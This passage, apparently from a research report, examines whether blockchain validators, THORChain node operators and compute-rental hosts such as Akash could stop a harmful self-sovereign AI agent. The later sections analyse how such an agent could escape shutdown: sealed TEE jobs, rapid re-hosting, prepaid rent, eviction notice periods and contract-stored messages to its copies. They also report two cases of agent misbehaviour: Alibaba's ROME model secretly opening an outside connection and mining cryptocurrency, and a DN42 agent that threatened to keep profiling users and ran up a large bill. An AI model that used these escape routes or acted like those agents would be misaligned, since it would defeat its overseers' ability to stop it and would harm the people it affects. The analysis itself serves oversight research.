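In November, the study found, Tornado Cash transactions waited an average of 29.3 seconds, while other transactions in the same blocks that paid similar fees waited 8.7 seconds. This comparison is a better measure of filtering than the 85% rise in Tornado Cash's average wait from 15.8 seconds in August, because Ethereum replaced its miners and changed how it timed blocks in between. The gap of about 21 seconds is roughly what one would expect from the number of filtered blocks. By then, 85% of blocks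 passed through relays. If Flashbots still carried 79% of those, two thirds of all blocks excluded Tornado Cash transactions, which should add 24 seconds to their average wait.

Yang and colleagues found a smaller effect, with sanctioned transactions waiting about 68% longer than regular ones. On either estimate, filtering by some of the industry's largest firms delayed sanctioned transactions by seconds.

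A delay of seconds hardly matters for a mixer. Tornado Cash's contracts set no deadlines, and its users have reason to wait before withdrawing, because an observer can more easily link a withdrawal to a deposit made just before it.

### Why did people stop using it?

Tornado Cash handled 16,347 deposits and withdrawals on Ethereum in July 2022 and 1,630 in October. Filtering by relays cannot have caused most of this fall, which began in the week of the sanctions, more than five weeks before the relays began work. In between, Ethermine was the only large miner whose behaviour clearly changed, and its share of the computing power was too small to delay transactions by more than a few seconds on average.

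Evidence from other networks supports this. Cristodaro and colleagues also studied Tornado Cash's contracts on BNB Chain and Polygon, where different validators make the blocks. Activity fell by more than 90% within a month on each of the three networks. They suggest the effect spread because the same wallets serve all three and many users moved their money through Ethereum before mixing it.

Losing the website probably mattered much more. It went offline soon after the sanctions began, and most people did not know how to use the contracts without it. GitHub, where programmers share code, temporarily took down the project's pages, so others couldn't easily put up a copy. Infura and Alchemy, companies that connect many wallets to Ethereum, also blocked the sanctioned addresses.

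Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, froze all the USDC in the contracts. Its owners could no longer withdraw it, and nobody had a reason to deposit more. But most users were mixing ether, which has no issuer to freeze it, so the freeze explains only a small part of the fall.

People also had reason to be afraid, because using the service could now break US law and some financial applications refused customers who had received money from it. On all three networks, the pools for the largest deposits emptied first. On Ethereum, the 100-ether pool nearly emptied, while the smaller ones declined more gradually. If the missing website had been the main cause, small and inexperienced users should have left first. The pattern suggests that people with large sums were worried about the law or their reputation.

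Each departure left the remaining users with fewer deposits to hide among, so they had less privacy and less reason to stay. Within 18 months the Ethereum pools lost more than two thirds of their ether.

Nobody can say precisely how much each cause contributed, since several took effect in the same week. Cristodaro and colleagues point out that they had no similar unsanctioned mixer to compare with Tornado Cash, and they could not see how many users had moved to other services.

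The immutable contracts helped keep Tornado Cash running, as a comparison with the bitcoin mixer Blender.io shows. OFAC had sanctioned Blender.io in May 2022. The mixer's operators took in customers' coins themselves and sent other coins back, so the service depended on them and their website. Customers deposited 351 bitcoins in the month before the sanctions. Wahrstätter and colleagues found no activity afterwards, probably because the website had gone. Tornado Cash also lost its website but kept about a tenth of its use.

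The remaining weekly deposits and withdrawals on Ethereum settled in the low hundreds and stayed there. They showed no visible change between the end of the sanctions in March 2025 and 19 June, when the data of Cristodaro and colleagues end. (They report a partial recovery in their paper's opening summary, but their weekly counts don't show one.) The service also remained useful to people who weren't afraid of the law, such as the Cronos attacker, who used it in 2026.

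An agent that sells a service to the public could lose most of its customers in the same way, even if no validators took part. But an agent that earns money by trading with other programs has no customers who could be scared away. It would be in much the same position as the Cronos attacker, for whom the contracts worked as well as before.

### Lists that builders would have to obey

The filtering alarmed many Ethereum developers, who wanted the network to treat all valid transactions alike. Their main technical reply is a proposal called fork-choice enforced inclusion lists (FOCIL), or EIP-7805. *Hegotá*, a page on the Ethereum project's website, explains its purpose as getting valid transactions into blocks even when builders would rather leave them out. In each slot, the following would happen:

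1. The protocol picks a committee of 16 validators at random.
2. Each member publishes a list of pending transactions that it has seen.
3. The builder of the next block must include every transaction on any of the lists, provided it is valid and there is room.
4. Other validators compare the block with the lists they have received and withhold their votes if a required transaction is missing.

A single committee member can get a transaction included by listing it. If a share c of all validators leaves an agent's transactions off their lists, the chance that all 16 committee members do so is c^16. If half the validators do this, the chance is about 1 in 65,000. The table compares the resulting waits with those under the present rules, assuming builders obey the lists and validators enforce them.

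| Share of validators who leave the agent out | Average wait now | Average wait with FOCIL |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 22 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 90% | 2 minutes | 15 seconds |
| 99% | 20 minutes | 81 seconds |
| 99.9% | 3 hours 20 minutes | 13 minutes |

Committee members could still be bribed to leave out a particular transaction, since they earn nothing for listing it and pay no penalty for omitting it. Spiesberger and Hartenstein calculate that bribing the whole committee would cost at most €1.54 per slot for a typical transaction, or about €460 an hour, compared with €30 an hour today. They assume that every member takes any profitable bribe, but the attempt would fail if even one refused.

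They propose a stricter system in which each builder must publish a list of the transactions it left out. The next builder must include them or lose its whole block reward. Keeping a transaction out for ten slots would cost at least €141, against about €15 under FOCIL. They also found that builders leave out transactions all the time, whether or not sanctions are involved. In September 2025, builders delayed 1.78 million transactions that paid enough to get into an earlier block. Builders often do this to make room for more profitable transactions.

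FOCIL has no place in Ethereum's near future, though. Its developers have postponed it repeatedly:

- In January 2026, Ethereum Foundation's *Checkpoint 8* (2026) reported that they had moved it out of the Glamsterdam upgrade to keep that upgrade small.
- By April they had made it one of the main features of the following upgrade, Hegotá, according to Ethereum Foundation's *Checkpoint 9* (2026).
- They planned a first test network for 31 August, and in September it was still one of two proposals that had to be in the upgrade, as reported in The Defiant's *Ethereum Foundation Sets 2029 Quantum Target and Narrows Hegotá Scope*.
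- On 3 December they agreed to remove it from Hegotá as well, according to Basis Desk's *Ethereum Core Devs Drop FOCIL from Hegotá Fork* (2026). They were due to confirm the decision the following week.

FOCIL's champions led its withdrawal, and all six teams that write Ethereum's transaction-processing software supported it. Some developers considered FOCIL too complex or not ready. They also wanted to focus on signatures that quantum computers can't forge, which had become more urgent as AI models found weaknesses in existing cryptography. Basis Desk's *Ethlabs Proposes Ethereum Post-Quantum Pivot for 2027* (2026) reported that in November a group called Ethlabs had asked for this change of priorities. The developers did not reject the idea of inclusion lists, but there is now no date for introducing them.

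For now, a few builders and relays can slow down an agent on Ethereum, much as Flashbots slowed down Tornado Cash. FOCIL would largely remove this option, because its inclusion lists would protect a harmful agent's payments like anyone else's. Only a majority of validators could then keep the agent out.

FOCIL would also make it harder for validators to avoid the legal question that the Tornado Cash case left open. A validator that feared breaking sanctions could leave the agent's transactions off its own list without penalty. But if another validator listed them, it would have to vote for a block containing them or give up part of its reward.

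## Why have operators failed to stop what many of them wanted stopped?

Ethereum's validators never formed a majority against Tornado Cash. On THORChain, a network for exchanging coins between blockchains, operators did form majorities against stolen money in February 2025, but none lasted. They halted trading in ether three times in one day and reopened it each time, the last time by 19 votes to 18. More than half of the nodes recorded no position.

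### Three halts in a day

THORChain runs its own blockchain, which had 90 active nodes at the time. Together the nodes control accounts on Bitcoin, Ethereum and other chains. A customer who wants bitcoin sends ether to one of these accounts, and the nodes sign a payment from their bitcoin account. Nobody checks who the customer is. Operators earn a share of the fees and must lock up at least about 300,000 RUNE, the network's own token, for each node.

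The thieves who robbed the exchange Bybit on 21 February used THORChain to turn stolen ether into bitcoin. On 26 February, the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) listed 51 Ethereum addresses. It encouraged, but did not order, businesses to block transactions with those addresses or derived from them. The notice addressed exchanges, bridges and the operators of nodes that connect applications to a blockchain, among others, but did not name THORChain. The thieves had already spread the money over thousands of addresses, so a filter that used only the FBI's list would have missed most of those addresses.

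THORChain's operators could stop all trading in ether, honest customers' included. Some wanted to do so while programmers wrote code to deal with the stolen funds, according to THORChain University's *TCU THORChain Updates Feb 2025* (2025), a community newsletter. The sequence of votes comes from an investigation by Cointelegraph, for which the firm Gray Wolf Analytics reconstructed the record independently. 채 (2026), in *THORChain 이더 거래 19대 18로 재개…찬성 19표는 지갑 10개에서 나왔다*, a Korean article about the investigation, gives these figures:

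| Time | What happened | Votes to halt | Votes to trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February, morning | Trading halts | 3 | 1 |
| 23 minutes later | Trading reopens | 3 | 4 |
| Evening | Trading halts | 17 | 10 |
| 21:11 UTC | A routine rotation of nodes erases the votes; the halt stays in force | 0 | 0 |
| 5 minutes later | Trading reopens | 0 | 3 |
| Less than half an hour later | Trading halts | 6 | 5 |
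| Early on 28 February | Trading reopens for good | 18 | 19 |

The thieves finished moving the stolen money within days. The Defiant's *Should THORChain Have Processed Bybit Hack Funds?* reports that nearly three quarters of it, or about $1 billion, went through THORChain.

### Three votes are enough

Each active node has one vote, whatever the size of its deposit, and one operator may run several nodes. A halt on ether trading is one of the network's operational settings. Operators can change such a setting with as few as three votes, as long as more nodes vote for the change than against it. Nodes that don't vote have no effect on the result.

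This makes a halt very easy to start, since three nodes are only 3.3% of the network, but just as easy to end. In the morning, four operators reversed the halt that three had started, and the other 83 nodes had not voted.

The rotation of nodes, which the network calls churning, made a halt even harder to maintain. At intervals, nodes from a waiting list replace some of the active ones. Each rotation deletes every vote on operational settings but leaves the settings unchanged. On the evening of 27 February, 17 nodes had voted for the halt. The rotation deleted their votes, so the three operators who then voted to reopen trading met no opposition. The operators of those 17 nodes could have voted again, but only if they were at their computers within five minutes and knew that their votes had been deleted.

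The 53 silent nodes therefore mattered a great deal, because the rule for counting them would have decided the outcome. The last vote comes out differently under other rules that a network could reasonably adopt:

| Rule | Votes required | Result with 18 to halt and 19 to trade |
|---|---|---|
| More votes than the other side (the actual rule) | 19 | Trading reopens |
| A halt needs the support of most active nodes | 46 to halt | Trading reopens |
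| Ending a halt needs the support of most active nodes | 46 to trade | Trading stays halted |
| Ending a halt needs more than two thirds | 61 to trade | Trading stays halted |

Under the actual rule, one more vote for the halt would have produced a tie, and trading would have stayed shut for the moment. But only a fifth of the nodes were on record for the halt when it ended, and about as many were against it, so it would be wrong to call the operators a frustrated majority. Nobody knows what the silent operators thought. Some may have been asleep, and others may have been content to let someone else decide.

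THORChain's designers also made it difficult for operators to organise. *Governance*, a page of THORChain's official documentation, explains that the network keeps voting to a minimum so that nodes can't coordinate or learn one another's identities. This is meant to prevent collusion, since the nodes together hold customers' money. The same page acknowledges that this makes emergency changes difficult. This design probably hurt the supporters of the halt when they needed to vote again quickly, whereas someone who runs six nodes can cast six votes without coordinating with anyone.

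Operators had a more durable remedy, but it needed far more support. If 67% of nodes stop watching a chain, the network drops it altogether and returns customers' assets. For Ethereum, that would have taken 61 of the 90 nodes.

A single operator could also have paused the entire network for 720 blocks, which THORChain's *Emergency Procedures* puts at about an hour and a half. Each additional operator who uses the command adds 720 blocks, and each opposing command removes 720. When THORChain introduced this power, it limited each node to one pause per rotation. Together, the 18 nodes that wanted the halt could have stopped the network for about 27 hours, but their opponents could have cancelled the pauses. It is not known whether anyone considered this in February 2025.

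### Who cast the votes?

The 19 nodes that reopened trading were registered to only ten wallets. One wallet had six of the nodes and another had five. On the other side, four wallets had 15 of the 18 nodes.

Investigators then compared signing keys and payments and found links that the registrations didn't show. They sorted 17 of the 19 votes into three groups:

- Six came from nodes in one wallet, all within six seconds of one another.
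- Six came from two wallets that shared three signing keys. Any one of those keys was enough to approve a transaction from either wallet.
- Five came from nodes registered to five separate wallets.

The majority for trading may disappear if votes are counted by owner instead of by node or wallet. The 37 nodes that took part belonged to 16 wallets. If no wallet voted on both sides, ten wallets voted to trade and six to halt, which is a less close result than the count by node. But if each of the three groups had a single owner, at most five owners voted to trade and as many as six voted to halt, though there may be undiscovered links among those six as well. If any one of the three groups had not taken part, the vote to reopen would have failed.

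It remains unknown who directed these votes. The investigation connected the wallet with six nodes to Chad Barraford, a co-founder of THORChain. It found an indirect financial link between that wallet and the Ethereum wallet of an art marketplace account that owned a picture identical to Barraford's GitHub profile photo. Barraford has said in an interview that he does not run any THORChain nodes. Links like these suggest that wallets are related, but they can't establish who gave an instruction on a particular night.

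Voters on the losing side had complained about concentrated control at the time. An operator known as TCB, who voted for the halt, wrote on 27 February that a handful of people ran THORChain's infrastructure. TCB called laundering on this scale a national security matter and threatened to leave if the network could not keep North Korean money out. A core developer called Pluto announced the same day that he was leaving.

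### Reasons to leave it running

The operators who reopened trading had an argument from principle. JP Thorbjornsen, a member of the early development team, told DL News that node operators were not there to form opinions about who should use the chain. On this view, customers trust THORChain with their money because its operators don't choose who may use it, and operators who block a thief could later block a dissident. Anyone who thinks Ethereum was right not to reverse its ledger after the same theft accepts some version of this argument, although the two decisions aren't quite alike. Reversing the ledger would have undone other people's completed payments, while a halt on THORChain only made them wait or trade elsewhere.

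The principle was also profitable. The Defiant reports that THORChain earned $5.5 million from its role in the laundering. Divided equally among 90 nodes, that is about $61,000 each, or $367,000 for an operator with six, though the true figures must be lower because people who lend coins to the network also take a share of the fees. The fees were only about half a cent per dollar of the $1 billion that passed through. But a halt would have cost operators that income, while the benefit would have gone to Bybit.

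Operators would also have lost fees from honest users, who probably made up most of the business they would have turned away. The network handled $5.9 billion in swaps in the ten days from 22 February. If the thieves put about $1 billion through it once, they accounted for about 17% of the total.

Operators had good reason to worry about setting a precedent, because a bigger request followed. On 29 October 2026 thieves took $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance, and two days later the FBI published another list of addresses, this time calling on THORChain's operators by name. A specialist at the analysis firm TRM Labs called that "pretty extraordinary", according to AsiaOne's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026). More than $600 million of the stolen money had nevertheless gone through THORChain by late November, though this estimate may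 count some of it twice.

TRM Labs put the network's fees from this second round at no more than $1 million. That figure leaves out fees from honest customers, which operators considering a halt would also have had to weigh, so it is only weak evidence that principle mattered more to them than money.

Barraford defended the network in a video that November, saying that 98% of its trading served people's own financial freedom and that criminals would find another exchange if THORChain closed. The second claim has some support, since launderers also moved $342 million of the Binance money through services that mix many people's bitcoins in one transaction. But in 2025 the thieves sent nearly three quarters of what they stole through THORChain, so their other options were probably slower or more expensive. A delay of a few days can matter a great deal, because it gives token issuers and the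 exchanges further along time to freeze what they receive.

Blocking by address has also become harder. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that the Binance thieves used about 12,000 wallets on 11 blockchains and moved to a new wallet every 25 seconds. Tom Robinson, a co-founder of the analysis firm Elliptic, thought this was probably ordinary automation under human supervision, not an AI agent. An agent could do at least as well. When thieves change wallets this quickly, a list of addresses is out of date almost as soon as it is published, and operators can then only stop the thieves by stopping everyone.

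Fear of liability can push operators to block stolen money or to let it through. Knowingly handling it may expose them to prosecution, but blocking it shows that they have control, which makes it harder to refuse the next request or to tell a court that nobody runs the network. Greig reports that several platforms responded to the Binance theft by arguing that they were decentralized and could not stop anyone's transactions. THORChain's operators would struggle to make that argument because they stopped ether trading three times in a day.

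### When the network's own money is at risk

The same network has stopped much faster to protect itself. On 2 February 2025, less than three weeks before the Bybit theft, THORChain paused swaps on Ethereum without a vote after an alarm from a program that checks whether the network holds all the coins it owes. Swaps resumed within an hour, after the problem had gone away, as THORChain University reports. The first halt over the Bybit money came six days after the theft and lasted 23 minutes.

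In May 2026 an attacker stole from THORChain itself. The network's software detected the theft and automatically stopped signing payments, and the developers first estimated the loss at $7.4 million. They then urgently asked operators to close more of the network, which they said needed "3 votes only", according to a THORChain announcement. Banning a node required 63 of the 93 then active. The rules for halting had changed little since 2025, but no rival group of operators hurried to reopen trading. The developers expected the repair to take several days or longer, and one option under discussion was to make the operators whose nodes held the stolen coins pay for the loss from their deposits, THORChain told the community.

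Operators' written procedures also focus on protecting the network. *SOP for disabling a chain* (olegpetroveth, 2026), a set of instructions posted online in January 2026, tells node operators to "halt often, halt early" when they suspect a problem. Nearly all the reasons it lists, such as software faults, missing funds and coins that someone may have spent twice, concern the safety or working order of THORChain and the chains it connects to. The list does not include money stolen elsewhere.

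The designers had also given every node its own emergency pause because of earlier attacks on the network. Operators had noticed those attacks quickly, but either no setting could stop them or the administrator who controlled the settings hesitated to order a halt. The administrator also had an emergency override until the network removed it on 10 February 2025, eleven days before the theft from Bybit. THORChain's *Ruminations on Decentralization* compares using the override to a train driver braking for an obstacle without waiting for the rail supervisors, and cites a trading halt in January 2023 as an example.

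This comparison is somewhat unfair to the operators. Software can detect coins missing from the network's own accounts, which everyone agrees is bad, but no program on THORChain could distinguish stolen ether from legitimate ether. Even so, the operators knew by 27 February that a lot of stolen money was coming through, and the FBI had told them whose it was.

Chainflip, a competitor that also swaps coins between chains, responded differently to the Bybit theft. It announced an upgrade that would let the firms that bring it customers reject suspicious deposits. Its team said illicit money put the people who lend coins to the network at too much risk, according to CryptoNewz's *Crosschain Swap Protocol THORChain Sees Spike in Activity After Bybit Hack*.

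### Malware that nobody deletes

Fees can't explain every failure. Since 2023, criminals have stored instructions for malicious software in smart contracts, a technique that the security firm Guardio Labs named EtherHiding. In the cases Guardio described, the criminals broke into ordinary websites so that a visitor's browser would fetch code from a contract on BNB Chain and show a fake browser-update prompt. To change the code, they sent the contract a new transaction.

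Previously they had used an ordinary hosting company, which could take the files down, but a blockchain has no company that can do this. Google's security researchers reported in October 2025 that a North Korean group had also adopted the method, and that its updates cost less than two dollars each on average. Validators would lose very little income by refusing them.

BNB Chain's team told the journalist Brian Krebs in 2023 that it had blacklisted the addresses involved and built a tool to detect similar contracts. But Google found criminals still using the chain this way two years later. There is no well-known case of validators voting to remove such a contract.

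Refusing the criminals' transactions would have done limited good. Validators decide which transactions enter the ledger, but reading a contract requires no transaction. Anyone running a node with a copy of the ledger can read the contract without anyone else's agreement. Validators could have kept new instructions from reaching the contract, but the old ones would have stayed readable, even if the chain had halted. A hard fork could have deleted them from the ledger's current state, but not from the copies people already had.

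The malware Google studied reached the chain through commercial services that read it for customers. Some of these companies acted quickly when Google contacted them, and others did not answer. Validators would find it equally hard to silence an agent that left messages for its copies in a smart contract, but the agent would be easier to cut off if its copies all depended on one such service.

### Which conditions make operators fail?

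Four conditions seem to have worked against the halt on THORChain in 2025: the harm fell on outsiders, stopping cost the operators revenue, abstaining carried no penalty, and the network resumed unless people kept voting to halt it. If these conditions explain the failure, at least some of them should be absent from a halt that lasted. The Cosmos Hub's 25-hour halt in September 2026 is a good test because the theft that prompted it took place on another chain.

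| Condition | THORChain, February 2025 | THORChain, May 2026 | Cosmos Hub, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm falls on outsiders | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Stopping costs revenue | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Abstaining is free | Yes | Yes | No income during a halt |
| The default favours running | Yes | No, because software stopped payments automatically | Only until the chain stops |
| Result | Reopened within hours | Stayed stopped for repairs | Stayed stopped until validators had secured the money |

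Lost revenue alone doesn't prevent a halt, since operators accepted it in both successful cases. A halt is also possible when the victims are outsiders, though the Hub is an imperfect example because the stolen coins included a large amount of its own currency. Its validators may therefore have seen some of the victims as their own people.

The biggest difference is what happens when operators do nothing. Once the Hub has stopped, it stays stopped until validators with more than two thirds of the stake return, so a validator who stays offline helps prolong the halt. On THORChain, an operator who voted for a halt and then did nothing could lose that vote in a rotation, and three other operators could reopen trading.

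The default may be only part of the explanation. The Hub's validators had a definite task, moving a known sum out of a known account, and nobody was defending the thief's right to use the chain. THORChain's operators were deciding whether to turn away paying customers for as long as the thieves kept coming. If the Hub's validators had faced an open-ended stoppage, they might have lost patience too.

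A harmful agent would often resemble the thieves on THORChain more than the one on the Hub. It might hurt people who have never used the network while paying the operators a fee for every transaction, and there might be no clear point at which they had finished stopping it. When most nodes are silent, the agent might also get enough votes to lift a halt if it could afford the deposits for a few nodes of its own or persuade a few operators to help.

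## Can the owners of rented computers find an agent and switch it off?

The owner of a rented computer can end any job running on it, but may not be able to tell which program a sealed job is running. An agent that loses one host may also be running on another within minutes. A vote like THORChain's can stop a ledger, but it doesn't stop the ordinary processors that run an agent's model. Stopping an agent is also harder for the owners of those processors than halting a chain is for validators, because the agent needs only one owner to accept it.

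### How a job reaches a host

On Akash, the computer-rental market whose ledger runs on the Cosmos voting software, customers and machine owners find each other through an auction. Akash Network's *Providers & Leases* gives the steps:

1. The customer publishes an order on the blockchain, listing the processors, memory and storage the job needs.
2. Hosts' software checks the order and bids automatically. Most bids arrive within 30 to 120 seconds.
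3. The customer accepts a bid, and the blockchain records a lease about six seconds later.
4. The customer sends the host a manifest, a file that describes the program and its settings. It travels over a direct, encrypted connection and never enters the ledger.
5. The host runs the program and earns rent from the customer's deposit with every block.

The host wins the job before learning what it is. Anyone can look up on the ledger which account rents from which host and at what price, but validators would not see a harmful program there.

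Akash's validators could still end the job indirectly by keeping the agent's payments out of blocks, so that it could not top up its deposit. When the deposit runs out, the program stops, and the customer has to place a new order to restart it. But an agent that had paid a month's rent in advance would have a month to find computing elsewhere.

### What the owner can see

The owner of an ordinary rented machine can check a suspicious job by reading its instructions in memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents this by encrypting the memory, as Akash Network's *Confidential Compute* explains. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* says a TEE also disables the debugging tools that would let someone watch or alter the program as it runs. Hu and Rong conclude that the owner of such a machine "literally cannot know what computation they are hosting."

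The owner of a rented computer can still learn some things about a sealed job. The owner knows which account is paying and how much memory the job uses. The job's internet traffic also passes through the owner's equipment, so the owner can record which addresses the job contacts and how much data it sends, even when encryption hides the contents. On Akash, the manifest names the software package to run, and sealed jobs can only use packages from public libraries, so the owner can download the same package and examine it. This may not reveal much, because Akash recommends that customers with AI models use a small general-purpose package that downloads the model after it starts, and thousands of harmless customers might use the same one.

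Traffic alone can reveal an agent. Researchers connected with Alibaba described a case in their technical report on ROME, a model they were training to carry out tasks on computers. Alibaba's cloud firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder, but the alerts kept returning. When the researchers compared the times of the alerts with the model's activity logs, they found that ROME had, without being asked, opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency. The owner of a TEE could also detect suspicious traffic without looking inside the program, but could not read a sealed agent's logs to confirm that it was the source.

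The seal can also break, and the blog Unmitigated Risk (2026), whose author supports the technology, describes a record of vulnerabilities that grows every year. Owners are well placed to exploit some of them because they have physical access to the machine. But few people who rent out a spare graphics processor would have the skill, and a network that sells privacy would be unlikely to encourage them to try.

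A network could instead require every sealed job to prove, through remote attestation, which program it runs. An agent could easily escape a list of banned programs because any change to a program gives it a new hash. A list of approved programs would work much better, but it would shut out every customer who writes their own software. Akash doesn't require this proof. It includes a component that answers attestation requests, but customers can turn it off.

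For now, sealed jobs are a small part of the problem on Akash, which calls the feature experimental and limits it to hosts with suitable hardware.

### Is it true that nobody can terminate such an agent?

Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, write that an agent on a blockchain can go bankrupt but cannot die, and that anyone can revive a bankrupt agent by sending it money. Hu and Rong similarly argue that the system's design may leave nobody able to obey an order to end an agent.

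These claims apply much better to an agent's contracts and savings than to its model. Every node on the blockchain has a copy of each contract, but the model may run on only one machine, and its owner can unplug it without knowing anything about the program running on it.

The owner may have to stop many other customers' jobs too. Imagine a data centre that runs 200 sealed jobs and learns that one of them is an agent with a busy public account. It could pause half the jobs and see whether the account went quiet, then repeat the test on whichever half contained the agent. Eight rounds would be enough, since eight halvings can single out one job among 256. Every round would interrupt innocent customers, and the method would fail if the agent had a second copy elsewhere or acted too rarely for anyone to notice a pause.

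Restarting is the bigger difficulty. If an evicted agent has kept a copy of its memory and keys, it needs about two minutes to rent another machine on Akash, plus the time to load its model. Let F be the average time hosts need to find the agent after each move, and M the time it needs to move. The share of the time it is running is then

F / (F + M).

If hosts take a day to find the agent and it takes five minutes to move to another computer, it runs 99.7% of the time. To keep it offline half the time, hosts would have to find it within five minutes of every arrival. Each eviction could still make the agent lose recent memory or unfinished work.

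Akash Network's *Resource Reclamation*, a change completed in June 2026, also lets customers require any host that bids to promise between one hour and 30 days' notice before evicting them. The host must announce that it wants the machine back and then wait. Akash Network's *Lease Management* confirms that the blockchain rejects any attempt by the host to close the lease before the notice period ends. The customer may leave at any time, and when it does, the network automatically publishes a new order with the same notice requirement.

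The change was meant for ordinary maintenance, so that customers don't lose data when a host replaces its hardware. It would also let an evicted agent move elsewhere in an orderly way. But the rule applies only to the lease on the ledger, so an owner who is alarmed enough can still cut the power and accept the damage to their reputation.

A host that closes a lease must choose one of four reasons: an unstable job or environment, planned decommissioning, a manifest that never arrived, or an unspecified reason. None of these covers a harmful program. A host that evicted an agent would probably have to choose "unspecified", so the next host would not learn why the lease was closed.

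### One willing host is enough

Validators can stop a chain without persuading all of their colleagues. If a Cosmos-type chain had 1,000 equal validators and each independently had only a 40% chance of joining a halt, the chance of reaching the necessary third would be above 99.99%. In a market for computers, by contrast, the hosts have to be practically unanimous, because the agent can keep running if a single suitable host accepts it.

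If each of n hosts refuses independently with probability p, the chance that all of them refuse is pⁿ. For 1,000 hosts, this gives:

| Chance that each host refuses | Hosts expected to accept | Chance that all refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.999% | 0.01 | 99% |

Even if 99% of hosts reliably refuse, the agent will almost certainly find a machine. Each host would have to be about 99.93% likely to refuse for the agent to have a 50% chance of being shut out. Some of the hosts who accept the agent might sympathize with it or want its money, but most would probably not have heard about it.

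The chance that every host refuses an agent depends heavily on how many hosts can run it, and special requirements reduce that number. If only 30 of the 1,000 hosts had a TEE and a graphics processor large enough for the agent's model, the chance that all 30 refused would be 74%. The agent could use more hosts if it gave up the TEE, but then any host it ran on could read its memory and take its keys.

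These figures cover only one market, Akash. An agent shut out of it could try another network or an ordinary cloud company, and the chance of closing every market to it at once is even smaller.

### Shared lists and single schedulers

The calculation assumes that hosts decide separately, but they don't have to. If 990 of the 1,000 hosts automatically followed one blocklist and the other ten each refused with 99% probability, the chance of shutting the agent out would rise from 0.004% to 90%. With a single scheduler, a service that assigns every job to a machine, the chance would be 99% if its operator were as likely to refuse as each host.

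Hosts that share a blocklist also share its mistakes. The easiest way to list an agent is by the account that places the order, but an agent can change accounts in seconds. If the list covered the agent's current account only half the time, all 990 hosts would let it in the other half of the time, and the 90% would fall to 45%. Whoever controlled the list could also shut a competitor or a dissident out of nearly the whole market.

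Akash has been working towards such a list for years. A group that aimed to give hosts control over the applications on their machines first met on 22 December 2022, according to Akash Network's *wg content moderation*. Meanwhile, some hosts wrote their own scripts to close jobs that ran unwanted software. *Provider Content Moderation* (Murty, 2024) proposed a database of offensive applications, sorted by region, that hosts could adapt to their own rules. The proposal is still a draft and is due to be completed at the end of 2026. Its stated purpose is to protect hosts' reputations, so it may do little about an agent that harms people without embarrassing its host.

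### What other networks can do

The Internet Computer is unusual because its nodes run whole applications as well as keeping a ledger. Several nodes hold copies of each program, and people who have locked up the network's token can vote to delete a program. The network as a whole therefore has a power that Akash lacks, but individual machine owners have less power than they do on Akash.

Nintendo sent a copyright notice to the owner of one of the network's machines after someone uploaded a program for playing *Super Mario 64*. DFINITY Foundation's *Upcoming proposal and discussion on content moderation* reports that the owner forwarded the notice to the foundation, which develops the network, on 6 December 2021, nine days after the upload. The network had close to 400 active machines at the time. DFINITY Foundation's *Nintendo Incident* explains that the owner could switch off their own machine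 and lose the income from it, but the program would keep running on others. The owner's only other option was to propose a vote, which anyone could do.

The DFINITY Foundation announced a vote on deleting the game and said it would abstain. One forum user reported an early count of 5.2 million votes for deletion and 6,200 against. Before the vote ended, the person who had uploaded the game removed it, and the foundation then voted against deletion because there was nothing left to delete. It is therefore unknown whether the voters would have approved the deletion.

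Deleting a program might achieve little. The DFINITY Foundation conceded that not much would stop somebody from uploading the program again, apart from a fee worth about $3, and that removals could become a game of "whack-a-mole". Many voters complained that they had not had enough time for discussion, so the network raised its minimum voting period to four days. A longer vote makes a rash deletion less likely but gives a harmful agent more time to prepare.

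Bittensor, which pays computer owners in its own token for AI work, can stop transactions on its ledger much faster. On 2 July 2024, a thief began emptying users' wallets using a tampered software package and took about $8 million. According to its own timeline, the Opentensor Foundation noticed unusual transfers after 20 minutes. Fifteen minutes later, it cut its validators off from the network and put the chain into "safe mode", in which the chain produced blocks but accepted no transactions. The foundation could act quickly because it ran the validators itself and didn't have to persuade anyone else. Safe mode stopped payments, but the computers doing the AI work belonged to other people, who had no reason to switch them off at once.

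Phala says it hosts the Spore.fun agents on its own servers, so it could cut power to those servers regardless of the network's smart contracts. io.net joins many owners' processors into clusters, and whoever runs its matching service could shut a customer out of all of them by refusing to serve that customer.

| Network | Who could stop a job | Recorded use |
|---|---|---|
| Akash | Each host, on its own machines | Hosts closed jobs running unwanted software; no shared list yet |
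| Internet Computer | Token holders, by a vote to delete the program | Vote in 2021, overtaken when the uploader removed the game |
| Bittensor | Each machine owner; the foundation could stop payments | Safe mode in 2024, 35 minutes after a theft began |
| Phala | The company, for agents on its own servers | No well-known case |
| io.net | Each machine owner, and possibly the matching service | No well-known case |

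No recorded use was against a self-sovereign agent. In the two best-documented cases, the operators were dealing with a video game and a theft, and could identify both without inspecting a sealed program.

### Kept out of a hobby network

In May 2026, volunteers confronted a misbehaving AI agent on DN42, a network whose members connect their own equipment to practise the routing methods that large internet providers use. A newcomer has to enter its details in a shared registry and then find at least one member willing to connect to it. Lan Tian (2026) describes the incident from a member's point of view in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*.

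On 9 May the agent asked DN42's administrators to register it so that it could index the network. It said that its instructions did not allow it to write the necessary code, and that its owner's key for Amazon Web Services (AWS) would expire the following week. The administrators pointed it to the registration guide and closed the request.

The agent came back with a proper application. *Runaway AI agent on DN42 & Etiquette for sharing AI output* (2026), a summary of the affair, reports that the agent claimed to have already rented five powerful AWS machines to scan the network every hour. DN42's members don't usually object to scans, but Lan Tian explains that they expect anyone running one to announce it first, let people opt out and keep the traffic reasonable. When members raised these points, the agent joined their chat channel and said it would keep profiling users unless each of them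 opted out, and they banned it. It also published a website with notes on how people in the channel behaved.

About 24 hours after the incident began, the owner discovered the AWS charges and shut the agent down. The bill came to $6,531.30. The owner then asked the administrators to approve the application so the agent could restart on a smaller scale.

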